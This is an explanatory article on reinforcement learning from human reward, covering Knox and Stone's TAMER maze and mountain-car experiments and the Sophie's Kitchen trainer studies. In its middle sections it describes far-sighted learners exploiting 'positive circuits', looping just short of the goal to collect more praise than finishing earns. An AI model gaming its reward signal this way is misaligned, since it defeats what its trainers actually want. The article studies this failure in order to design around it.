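# Learning from human reward signals: how machines should interpret the feedback of non-expert users

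## Reinforcement learning when a person supplies the reward

Learning from human reward is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the trainer, watches a program or robot act and teaches it by signalling approval or disapproval. The signal may be a key press, a mouse click or a spoken "good" or "bad". Software turns each signal into a positive or negative number, called the human reward, and the learner uses these numbers to choose its later actions. The trainer writes no code and is often also the user of the finished system.

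By the time Knox and Stone published *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), people had used rewards to train software on standard test problems such as balancing a pole, on Tetris, and in a simulated kitchen. They had also trained physical robots and Cobot, a software character in an online text community. Most of these projects used methods from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers usually apply these methods to rewards that a programmer has defined in advance. When a person gives the rewards by pressing keys, researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

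### The vocabulary, in a corridor of four cells

A simulated robot moves along a row of four cells labelled A, B, C and G. It starts in A, and G is the goal. It can move one cell left or right, but if it tries to move left from A, it hits the wall and stays in A.

The **state**, s, is the learner's situation at a given moment, here the cell it occupies. An **action**, a, is a choice open to it, here left or right. A **policy**, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, a = π(s), such as "always go right". The transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The **reward function**, R(s, a), defines the task by assigning a number to each state and action. In a simple reward function that Knox and Stone give for goal-seeking tasks, a move that reaches the goal receives 0 and every other move receives −1. The states, actions, transition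 function and reward function together form a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each choice affects what comes next.

A reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected **return**, which is the sum of future rewards, each weighted by how soon it comes:

return = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The weight γ is the **discount factor**, a number from 0 to 1. A learner with γ = 0 is myopic, counting only the immediate reward, while one with γ = 1 counts a reward a thousand steps away as much as the next one. Under the reward function above, a robot that always goes right from A collects −1, −1 and 0, so its return is −2 at γ = 1, −1.9 at γ = 0.9 and −1 at γ = 0.

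Two **value functions** record what the learner can expect. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

The **advantage** is the difference between them, Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In the survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, it is the relative gain from an action over the average action the learner takes in that state. For the policy "always go right", with γ = 1 and an episode that ends at G, the corridor works out like this:

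| Cell | V | Q of right | Q of left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The advantage of going right is zero everywhere because the policy already goes right. When γ is 0, both moves score −1 in A and B, so a myopic learner has no basis for choosing between them. This reward function gives no information about direction until the robot is next to the goal, and only a learner that looks ahead can use it.

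The designer also has to decide what happens when the robot reaches G. In an episodic task, reaching G ends the episode. The robot starts again from A, and rewards from later episodes do not count towards the return of its earlier moves. In a continuing task, reaching G sends the robot back to A, and the rewards of the next trip count, discounted, towards the return of the moves in this one.

### Taking the reward function out

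*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses the term MDP\R, borrowed from Abbeel and Ng, for a Markov decision process without its reward function R. The states, the actions and their consequences remain, but nothing in the code marks one outcome as better than another. Instead, a human trainer watches the learner and occasionally sends a positive or negative number that reflects her opinion of what it has just done. The learner must then find the best possible policy by a standard that the trainer understands but the learner cannot compute.

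Some systems keep the coded reward function, R, and let the trainer add to it. But R, together with the rest of the MDP, already determines which policies are optimal, so a trainer who wants something else is competing with the programmer. Without R, the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour, and she can change her mind during training. A more practical reason to omit R is that often nobody could have written it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that defining a valid reward function can be as hard as solving the problem itself. They add that where the judgement is a matter of taste, a true reward function may not exist.

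A trainer's feedback is much messier than the coded reward function R it replaces. A coded function immediately returns a number for every state and action, and the number is the same each time. A trainer responds to only some actions, and she is always late by at least her reaction time. In the grid-world experiments that Knox and Stone ran for the 2014 article, the robot moved about every 800 milliseconds, so a key press could easily arrive after the next move had begun. The software then has to decide which earlier action the press was about, a problem known as credit assignment. The experimenters did not tell the trainers that the two keys stood for +1 and −1. They said only that faster pressing meant stronger feedback and that small delays did no harm.

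### Why people who cannot program matter here

Learning from human reward is worth these difficulties because so many people can act as trainers. A trainer only has to watch the behaviour, judge how good it is and send a signal. Other ways of instructing a machine require more. Writing a reward function takes programming. Giving advice, in the technical sense of naming an action for the learner to take whenever some condition holds, mostly meant writing in a scripting language when Knox and Stone surveyed the field in 2009. Language models have since weakened that objection to advice, but they don't address the survey's other objection, that a trainer can often tell that something went badly without being able to say why.

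Demonstration has its own difficulty, since the teacher must be able to do the task. Some robots have more motors than any simple controller can handle, and flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Many people who could not fly one can still see whether it is flying well. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help.

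Researchers are careful not to overstate how easy it is to train a machine with human reward. Knox and Stone speculate that giving reward takes less expertise and less mental effort than demonstration, and Zhang and colleagues allow that results may still depend on how skilled a trainer is at evaluating. A key press also gives the algorithm only one number, with no reason or correction, so it is important to interpret that number correctly.

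### What "shaping" means, and to whom

Researchers took much of the idea of training machines by reward and punishment from animal training, along with some confusing vocabulary. They use the word "shaping" for three different practices.

In psychology, shaping is B. F. Skinner's term for the reinforcement of successive approximations. The trainer rewards the closest thing to the target behavior that the animal already does, and then rewards only closer attempts. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* traces hand-shaping to a day in 1943 when Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". Skinner advised teaching a dog to hold its head high by picking a horizontal line on the far wall, rewarding the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then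 choosing a higher line. The same article contains the first printed description of the clicker as a training tool. The trainer follows the click with food until the click itself works as a reward.

Roboticists took up both ideas. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a computational model of successive approximation and its use on a mobile robot, which learned several distinct tasks. In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) adapted the clicker method to teach unusual actions and sequences of actions to an enhanced version of Sony's four-legged robot AIBO. In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, Blumberg and colleagues (2002) combined reinforcement learning with lessons from animal training for animated characters. Their simulated dog could learn a sequence of several actions and associate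 it with a spoken cue. Both dogs learned tricks for entertainment, however, and Knox and Stone point out that neither faced an explicit measure of performance. The results are therefore evidence that the approach can work, but give little indication of how well it works.

Knox and Stone use "shaping" to mean training by human reward. They say they take the word from the animal literature, but their working definition is looser than Skinner's because it covers any interactive training through positive and negative signals, whether or not the trainer gradually demands more. Their method, TAMER, which treats each press as a label on the action just taken, is shaping in this broader sense.

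Reinforcement learning researchers more often use "shaping" to mean adding extra reward to a coded reward function, so that the learner maximises the combination. The best-known version, potential-based shaping, computes the extra reward as a difference of state scores and leaves the best policy unchanged. This guarantee concerns the best policy under the coded reward function, R. An MDP\R has no R, so the guarantee does not apply when a trainer supplies all the reward, even though that is also called shaping.

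### What the learner maximises and what the trainer wants

Without the reward function R, the designer must decide how the learner should use the trainer's numerical feedback. Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective from the task objective. The learning objective is the quantity the algorithm maximises, and the designer chooses it. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and she judges the result by it. The learner has access to the task objective only through her feedback.

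Knox and Stone give the example of a trainer who wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action consistent with coming to her and withholds reward for the rest. The task objective is for the robot to reach her, while one possible learning objective is to maximise the expected sum of future human reward. A learner can do very well on this learning objective and badly on the task. Knox and Stone report that pairing this objective with this reward strategy typically causes that problem in certain settings.

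A robot that never reaches the goal may have either of two faults. It may be poor at maximising, in which case a better algorithm or more computing time should help. Or it may be good at maximising the wrong quantity, in which case better optimisation won't help and may make things worse. Knox and Stone designed their main grid-world experiments to tell these faults apart. The grid had only 30 states, and the program recalculated the value of each one about forty times between moves. The robot's behaviour was therefore nearly always close to the best its learning objective allowed, so the experimenters could attribute differences in its success to that objective. They could also measure success at the task, by counting steps to the goal, because they had told the trainers what to teach, whereas outside a laboratory only the trainer knows what the task is.

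Knox and Stone hold the designer responsible for choosing an objective that suits the reward people actually give. They accept that trainers can be taught how the algorithm uses their reward, and that trainers do seem to adjust to the system they are training. But they suggest that some intuitively appealing algorithms may stay incompatible with human training even after instruction and practice. Experiments with real trainers have to settle whether they do. The answer matters because a method that works only for carefully briefed trainers is less appealing to everyone else.

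### What a press might mean

In the corridor example, now with R deleted, a trainer watches the robot and wants it to reach G. She presses the +1 key each time it moves towards G. When it moves away, she presses nothing, and the software records a 0. She never uses the −1 key. If the robot goes right, left, then right three times, the software records +1, 0, +1, +1, +1, and the robot is at G.

A human onlooker could easily see what the trainer wants, but an algorithm needs an explicit rule for turning her numbers into a policy. Zhang and colleagues describe several rival interpretations, each of which leads to a different kind of learning method. A +1 may be a reward for the learner to accumulate over time. It may be a judgment of the move itself that already accounts for where the move leads, in which case it stands in for the action value Q under the policy she wants. It may compare the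 move with what the robot usually does in that state, which makes it an advantage. Or it may be evidence, sometimes mistaken, about which policy she has in mind. Her silence could also mean several things, including a reward of zero, mild disapproval, tacit approval, or that she has looked away.

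## What happens when a trainer's feedback is treated as the reward function

The simplest of these interpretations treats each press as a reward in the technical sense, like a number that a programmer writes into the reward function R. A reinforcement learner should maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, so on this interpretation the trainer wants the policy that collects the highest discounted sum of presses. A designer who accepts this argument only has to replace R with the trainer's key presses and run a standard algorithm.

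Many early designers treated a trainer's feedback as the reward function, at least tacitly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) observed that most earlier systems did not distinguish a person's input from other feedback from the environment. Their designers assumed that people would give feedback in the form the algorithm required. Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, instead treats the choice of learning objective as open.

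Software can turn a trainer's key presses into numbers, and in a small task it can find the policy that maximises their sum. But that sum covers every move, including moves that get the learner nowhere. A programmer who writes a reward function can check that finishing the task yields more total reward than wandering about, whereas a trainer who presses a key when she likes what she sees makes no such comparison.

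### The corridor with a trainer in it

Suppose the corridor task is episodic and the robot can already predict perfectly that the trainer will press +1 for each move towards G and nothing for a move away. From C it can step into G, which earns 1 and ends the episode. It can also step back to B for 0, return to C for +1, and repeat this forever. The return from turning back is

0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

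The loop is worth more than 1 whenever γ² + γ − 1 is positive, or when γ exceeds about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 49.75. The robot's best policy is to walk from A to C, as the trainer hopes, then turn back one step short of the goal and move between B and C for as long as she lets it.

She can stop this by pressing the +1 key about 50 times for the final move or by punishing every retreat. If each retreat is penalized by p, the loop is worth (γ − p) / (1 − γ²), and finishing is better only when p is more than γ² + γ − 1, which is about 0.97 at γ = 0.99. One press of the −1 key per retreat is just enough. If she overlooked one retreat in ten, the average penalty would fall to 0.9 and the loop would be worth about 4.5, well above the 1 she gives for finishing.

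| γ | Turning back at C forever | Presses needed for the final move | Penalty that each retreat must exceed | Always going right, if G leads back to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | none needed | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.71 | 2 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 5 | 0.71 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 50 | 0.97 | 100 |

In the last column the corridor is a continuing task, so after reaching G the robot continues from A and can keep collecting praise. Always going right earns +1 on every step and is worth 1 / (1 − γ), while shuttling between B and C earns +1 only on every other step. Reaching the goal is therefore better at every γ below 1, even though the trainer's feedback is the same.

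Knox and Stone call a loop of behaviour a **positive circuit** if it starts and ends in the same state and brings more praise than blame on each round. At γ = 1 the return from such a loop is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. Lowering γ slightly does not help much. At γ = 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per move, as in the corridor, still has a return of about 50. Opportunities to loop are also common, since the learner only needs to be able to return to an earlier state or stay where it is. Researchers who added extra rewards to coded tasks had already run into such loops. As far as Knox and Stone knew, their *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) was the first work to connect them with rewards given by people.

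### How much more people praise than blame

The corridor trainer is an extreme case because she never uses the −1 key. Real people do punish, so whether positive circuits matter in practice depends on how much more trainers reward than punish.

In the experiment by Thomaz and colleagues, 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by dragging a mouse to send rewards from −1 to 1. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. The researchers at first attributed this to the robot's improvement, since a better robot deserves more praise. But most participants (16 of the 18, according to Knox and Stone) already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly.

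Knox and Stone also reexamined two of their own experiments. In one, 27 people had trained a program to play Tetris. In the other, 19 had trained a program on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward in total than negative, and the last gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear even ten lines a game and, in many cases, averaged less than one.

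A small recent pilot supports the same conclusion and addresses the improvement explanation more directly. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to move a plush toy. Each participant saw two successes and two failures for each of two robot faces. A recorded robot cannot improve, yet participants gave 2.65 positive signals for every negative one when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plainer one. The difference between the faces could easily be due to chance (p = 0.061), and individuals varied a great deal. Still, both averages are well above the one-to-one ratio that equal numbers of successes and failures might suggest.

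Eggers and colleagues also tried a remedy. Their program scores the trainer's feedback against a coded reward function and, when the score drops too low, randomly flips some of the praise into blame. In a small simulated maze, this helped when two-thirds of the feedback was positive. But because the remedy needs a coded reward function, it can't be used when the trainer is supposed to replace one. It also addresses a somewhat different fault. The method they modified, TAMER, acts at γ = 0, so future praise cannot lead it into a loop. TAMER gets stuck only when misplaced praise makes a wrong move look like the best immediate choice.

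### The discount factors that earlier designers chose

Programmers who write a reward function themselves rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, and for episodic tasks with a goal they conventionally use γ = 1. Knox and Stone looked up the value in every earlier project on learning from human reward, writing to the researchers when the publications did not give it. In episodic tasks, they found 0.75 for the cake-baking robot and 0.9 for a robot trained by voice. In continuing tasks, the values were 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 elsewhere. The 0.99 came from work on training a prosthetic arm, and it still discounted future reward steeply because each time step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 0.134 of an immediate one.

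Nobody had remarked on this pattern before. The corridor suggests how it may have arisen. At γ = 0.75 the loop is worth 1.71, so a trainer who presses twice at the goal instead of once unknowingly solves the problem. At 0.9 she needs five presses, which an enthusiastic trainer might manage, but at 0.99 she needs 50. Designers who tried several values and kept whichever one worked would have tended to choose low ones, though Knox and Stone do not report how the designers chose.

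### Raising the discount factor in episodic tasks

Knox and Stone's 2014 article examines the problem in six analyses. The earliest used previously recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained agents in the mountain car experiment. From each person's feedback, Knox and Stone built a fixed model that predicts the reward that person would give for any action in any state. They then had a reinforcement learner maximise the predicted reward at discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each.

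At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car failing to reach the hilltop within 400 steps by the end of learning. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did the same. Yet for every model, the learner accumulated more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Performance at γ = 1 typically began well and then collapsed, presumably once the learner had found a circuit. Knox and Stone watched the cars trained on five of the models, and each kept cycling through roughly the same states.

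An acknowledged weakness of the design is that the 19 people had been training a learner that acted at γ = 0. Trainers faced with a far-sighted learner might notice it circling and start to punish it.

To find out, Knox and Stone needed a learner that would plan ahead while a person was still training it. They built one called VI-TAMER, which runs two processes side by side:

- TAMER converts the trainer's presses into a model, R̂(s, a), that predicts the human reward for taking action a in state s. It revises the model as new presses arrive.
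- Value iteration, a standard planning method, goes through every state and replaces its value with the best available total, V(s) ← maxₐ [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]. It repeats this sweep every 20 milliseconds.

At each step the robot takes the action with the largest bracketed total. When the trainer changes her mind, the robot's behaviour changes within a few steps. The method needs the transition function T in advance, which is easy to supply for a maze. When γ = 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER becomes ordinary TAMER.

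The trainers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to teach "Kermitbot", a robot frog lost in the 30-cell maze of the grid-world experiments, to find water as fast as possible. The shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed the slash key to give reward and the z key to give punishment, and chose their own way of using them. Each trainer's robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or had taken 300 steps. After exclusions for incomplete logs, too little feedback and similar problems, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor.

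Success fell steadily as γ rose. Robots at γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than robots at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The groups were small, so the ranking of neighbouring values is uncertain, but the difference between the extremes is hard to attribute to chance.

Positive circuits would explain why the robots that never reached the water had the most positive trainers, which would otherwise be very odd. At every discount factor, Knox and Stone could separate these trainers from the rest by a threshold on the balance of praise to blame. The threshold fell as γ rose, so less praise was enough to keep a more far-sighted robot from reaching the goal.

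Trainers did adapt, as Knox and Stone had suspected. All of the trainers at γ = 0 gave more praise than blame, whereas most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more blame than praise. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Many trainers still did not adapt enough to prevent positive circuits. Knox and Stone found at least one in 35 of the 42 finished reward models (83.3%). Even among trainers who gave more blame than praise, half had created one. The other seven models came from trainers who had given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of blame.

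This count describes what the robots would do if they maximised return at γ = 1, but many were trained at lower values and reached the water without trouble. The published figures also disagree. The article's preview of its results gives 86.6%, while *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives 66.7%, which is also the share of trainers in this experiment who gave more praise than blame. The better figure to use is 35 of 42, which the results sections of the 2012 and 2014 papers both report.

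Knox and Stone reject the easy repair of making every press negative, with strong approval as a small penalty and disapproval as a large one. The robot would then hurry to end the episode. They object that this assumes every ending is a good one, so a trainer could no longer teach the robot to avoid an ending such as falling down a hole.

### Making the goal a way back to the start

Knox and Stone next repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task, as in the last column of the corridor table. When the robot reached the water, it now went back to the start without the task ending. This changed only how the learner calculated return. The trainer saw no difference, because the robot had always reappeared at the start.

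This should help because, in a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task the constant is added only until the episode ends, so a positive one favours policies that prolong the episode. If a programmer adds 2 to the corridor's coded rewards of −1 and 0, they become 1 and 2. At γ = 0.99, wandering forever is then worth 100 and stepping into G is worth 2. A trainer who rewards every action generously has a similar effect.

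The argument applies only when the trainer's generosity is spread evenly. If the corridor trainer pressed five times for the move from B to C and once for each other move to the right, shuttling between B and C would earn an average reward of 2.5 per step, compared with about 2.33 for the full trip. The robot would therefore shuttle even in a continuing task. Experiments are needed to determine whether real trainers give rewards unevenly enough to cause this.

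Among 107 trainers, success in the maze was similar at discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and slightly higher at 0.99 than at the others. It was lower at γ = 1, which designers normally avoid in continuing tasks because an endless stream of praise then adds up to infinity. At γ of 0.9 and below, the more successful robots had the more positive trainers, as one might expect. Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 result as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from live human reward.

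These trainers were recruited separately from those in the episodic experiment, so differences between the two groups could have influenced the comparison. The results at γ = 0 provide a partial check, because a robot at γ = 0 ignores everything after the current move, which makes the episodic and continuing tasks identical for it. The two γ = 0 groups did not differ significantly, and the new one did slightly worse, so more capable trainers are an unlikely explanation for the improvement at high γ.

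### What a far-sighted learner can pick up

If γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 work equally well in a continuing task, a designer could reasonably choose γ = 0. Predicting the trainer's next press is an ordinary supervised learning problem, with better tools and fewer ways to fail than planning over a long future. Knox and Stone argue for the harder option because of what it lets the trainer convey. A myopic learner can only learn which move she likes in each situation, so she has to micromanage it. A far-sighted learner could in principle learn that she wants the water and then work out the route by itself. It could cope when the route changes, and might even find a better route than the one she knows.

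Two tests used the robots that had already reached the water five times. In the first, each robot started from each of ten cells off the best route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 robots trained at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells. Robots trained at lower discount factors were less successful. In the second test, the best route was blocked two cells below the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found a way round, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9, and none at 0.7 or 0.

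The blocked route provides the stronger evidence. When the usual route is open, a far-sighted robot that has learned only that moves along it earn praise has a reason to return to it from anywhere in the maze, and will then reach the water without having learned anything about water. Knox and Stone also note that robots trained at different discount factors may have had different amounts of experience in the ten cells. When the route is blocked, a robot cannot follow the old trail and needs some reason to reach the goal another way, and ten of the 19 failed to reach it.

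With a high discount factor γ, feedback can carry information about goals, but only if the trainer provides it. A trainer who gives +1 for every move she would have made herself and −1 for every other move describes only a policy, whatever the value of γ. Some participants described their own training in much this way.

### When the learner cannot plan over everything

VI-TAMER's success in the continuing maze depends on updating every cell many times between moves. No program can do that for a task with billions of states. Practical algorithms concentrate on states the learner could reach soon, which Knox and Stone call local bias.

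Knox and Stone also wrote a variant called aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current position. It chooses among them with a tree-search method that had worked well in the board game Go. At γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, the median robot first reached the water after 70 steps under VI-TAMER and after 250 under aVI-TAMER (p < 0.0001). The variant also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains much of the difference, because four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one move.

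They again attribute this to trainers giving mostly positive feedback. All values start at zero, so the cells the robot has visited soon look better than the ones it has not. The robot stays near them, so the planner updates them more and their values rise further. The trainer cannot praise moves close to the water, because the robot never makes any. In maps of the learned values, many distant cells are still at exactly zero, which supports this account.

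A standard fix is to start with optimistic values, so that unexplored places look attractive. In 2013 Knox and Stone ruled this out for complex tasks, because a robot that explores everything spends much of its time doing what the trainer has just told it not to do, which would exhaust and confuse them. By 2014 they thought that mild optimism, or a starting value near the average reward, might work, but they did not test this.

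With local bias, the continuing version of the maze lost its clear advantage, and overall success was about the same as in the episodic version. Robots that had once found the shortest route seemed to relapse less often in the continuing version (4 of 11, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version), but the sample is too small to be sure (p = 0.09).

The results were clearer in mountain car. Knox and Stone took the 19 fixed trainer models from the first analysis and ran the same learner, which also has a local bias, on a continuing version of the task. The learner did better on this version than on the original at every discount factor γ from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per episode at 0.3 and by 153 at 0.99. Performance on the continuing version was best at γ = 0.7, but only 8.4 steps better than at γ = 0, which was not a significant difference. It fell as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially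 poor above 0.9.

### A maze with a pit

All of these tasks ended only in success, so a trainer could get an episodic learner to the goal by doing nothing but punishing it. The learner would hurry to end the episode, which it could do only by reaching the goal. A drive to a destination can also end in a crash, which is usually quicker to reach. For the last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, a robot that received only punishment would now do best by going into the pit over and over.

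They ran both algorithms in both versions of the task at γ = 0.99, with 59 trainers in all. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best, leading on all six measures they compared, with p-values below 0.1 on five. They had also predicted that the pit would widen the gap between the continuing and episodic versions, because indiscriminate punishment would no longer work, but the gap did not widen for the locally biased learner.

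Surprisingly, in the episodic version, the weaker planner, aVI-TAMER, succeeded significantly more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER was worse at finding the positive circuits. If so, better planning did harm here, and a crude algorithm that appears to work with human reward might fail on a faster computer that lets it plan better.

Knox and Stone recommend that a learner either act myopically or treat its task as continuing whenever a trainer might want to teach it to reach a goal. For present applications they favour acting myopically, because most real tasks are too large for thorough planning and the problem of local bias remains unsolved, but they keep far-sighted learning as a research aim. Their evidence comes from one small maze and one car problem, with a single pair of keys and one set of instructions, and they warn that changing any of these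 could change the results. Still, it shows that a designer cannot take the literal reading for granted. In the 2012 paper they had already considered that, if γ = 0 turned out to be best in general, researchers might have to stop calling this feedback "reward", because the word could be confused with the quantity that reinforcement learners add up over time.

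## What people mean when they reward and punish a learner

If a trainer's key presses are not rewards in the technical sense, a designer needs to know what the trainer means by them. Researchers have studied this by asking people to train simulated learners and recording how they use praise and blame. In the earliest detailed study, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal at the MIT Media Lab looked for habits that a standard algorithm would misinterpret. Later, a group led by the cognitive scientist Mark Ho tested two explicit theories of what trainers are trying to do.

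### A kitchen and a reward slider

Thomaz and colleagues built a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which people train a robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot works between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on something else. To bake the cake, it must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states. Some, such as eggs in the oven, count as disasters and send the robot back to the start.

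The robot learns by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that stores an estimate of the action value Q for every action in every state. After each action it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, 0.3 in this study, controls how much one experience changes the estimate.

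The 18 participants could not operate the robot or tell it what to do. They could only send rewards with the slider and, while doing so, click on an object. The instructions said that the click told Sophie what the message was about, but the algorithm did not use it. Thomaz and colleagues included the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate. Participants trained the robot for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone. All but one trained it successfully.

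### Rewarding an action before it happens

The instructions described the messages as feedback, and Q-learning applies every reward to the action just taken. But many participants used rewards to guide the robot's next action. For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the rewards given to specific objects were for the object the robot had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. No useful step in the recipe leaves an empty bowl or tray there, so these rewards almost certainly meant "use this next". Many said in interviews that they had been trying to direct the robot's attention.

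An algorithm that treats this guidance as feedback can learn the opposite of what the trainer wants. Suppose the robot has just put the empty bowl back on the shelf, and the trainer sends +1 to the bowl because she wants the robot to pick it up again. Q-learning credits the reward to putting the bowl down. If all the estimates were 0, the estimate for that action rises to 0.3, and the robot becomes more likely to repeat it. Correcting for the trainer's reaction time would not help, because her message is about an action the robot has not taken yet.

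### Encouragement, and a changing picture of the robot

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that participants may have praised the robot more than they blamed it because they saw it as a pupil who needs encouragement. Several said they thought it would learn better from praise. But people may also have stopped punishing because it seemed to have no effect. When a trainer punishes an action, Q-learning lowers the action's estimated value, but the robot's behaviour may not change until it returns to the same state, so it can seem to ignore her for a long time. The experiment could not separate these explanations, so the evidence that people use reward to encourage is weaker than the evidence that they use it to guide.

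Participants also changed how they taught as they worked out how the robot learned. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving feedback, as users of an earlier system had. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Participants said they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were helping. Many also tried attaching rewards to objects at first, but stopped after noticing that it made no difference.

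This is sensible teaching, but it conflicts with the usual assumption that the reward function stays fixed during learning. A sudden increase in praise may mean that the robot has improved, or only that the trainer has changed her mind about how it learns. Q-learning would also benefit more from frequent rewards early on, before participants had discovered that rewards were useful.

### Giving guidance its own channel

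In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal describe changes they made to the robot in response to these findings. The most important change separates guidance from feedback. A trainer can now right-click on an object to draw a yellow square around it. The robot pauses before each action to allow time for this, then chooses at random among the actions that involve the marked object. Guidance affects only the choice of the next action, and the trainer still uses the slider to evaluate the last one. They also added a separate channel for general encouragement to find out whether people wanted one, though the algorithm still processed it as ordinary reward.

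In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) measured the effect of guidance. She first trained 20 robots herself on a simplified task, ten with guidance and ten without, using the same strict feedback routine for both groups. She then compared non-expert players who could give both guidance and feedback with others who could give only feedback.

| Average per training session | Thomaz, feedback only | Thomaz, with guidance | Her reduction | Non-experts' reduction |
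|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 6.4 | 4.5 | 30% | 48.8% |
| Actions needed | 151.5 | 92.6 | 39% | 54.9% |
| Failures before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 45% | 41.2% |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 40% | 49.6% |

The improvements are large, and the non-expert results come from the system's intended users. However, the guidance channel not only prevents misunderstandings but also lets a trainer rule out most of the robot's options before it acts, which should speed up learning even if nobody had ever misused the reward slider. The comparison therefore shows that guidance is valuable, but not how much harm the misread rewards did.

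Another change makes the robot's uncertainty visible. Before acting, the robot looks for one second at the object involved in each action that is tied, or nearly tied, for its highest rating. When it has several good options it therefore hesitates, which shows the trainer that it needs help and gives her time to provide it. Thomaz found that this gaze led people to give more guidance when the robot had many options and less when it had few. The gaze gives better information to trainers who were already adjusting their teaching to the robot's behaviour.

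After the last change, when the trainer punishes an action that has a natural opposite, the robot immediately undoes it, for instance by putting down what it has just picked up. Praise still works as before. Thomaz concludes that treating praise and punishment differently can make learning more efficient and robust.

### Controlling the robot directly

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, compared the redesigned robot with a system that hardly depends on feedback. They rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen with the guidance channel, the visible hesitation and the undo response. In their alternative, SPARC, the robot looks at the object or location involved before it acts, and the trainer has two seconds to choose a different action. If she does nothing, the robot goes ahead and the software records a reward of 0.25. If she intervenes,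 the robot carries out her chosen action and the software records a reward of 0.5, so she never has to send a reward herself.

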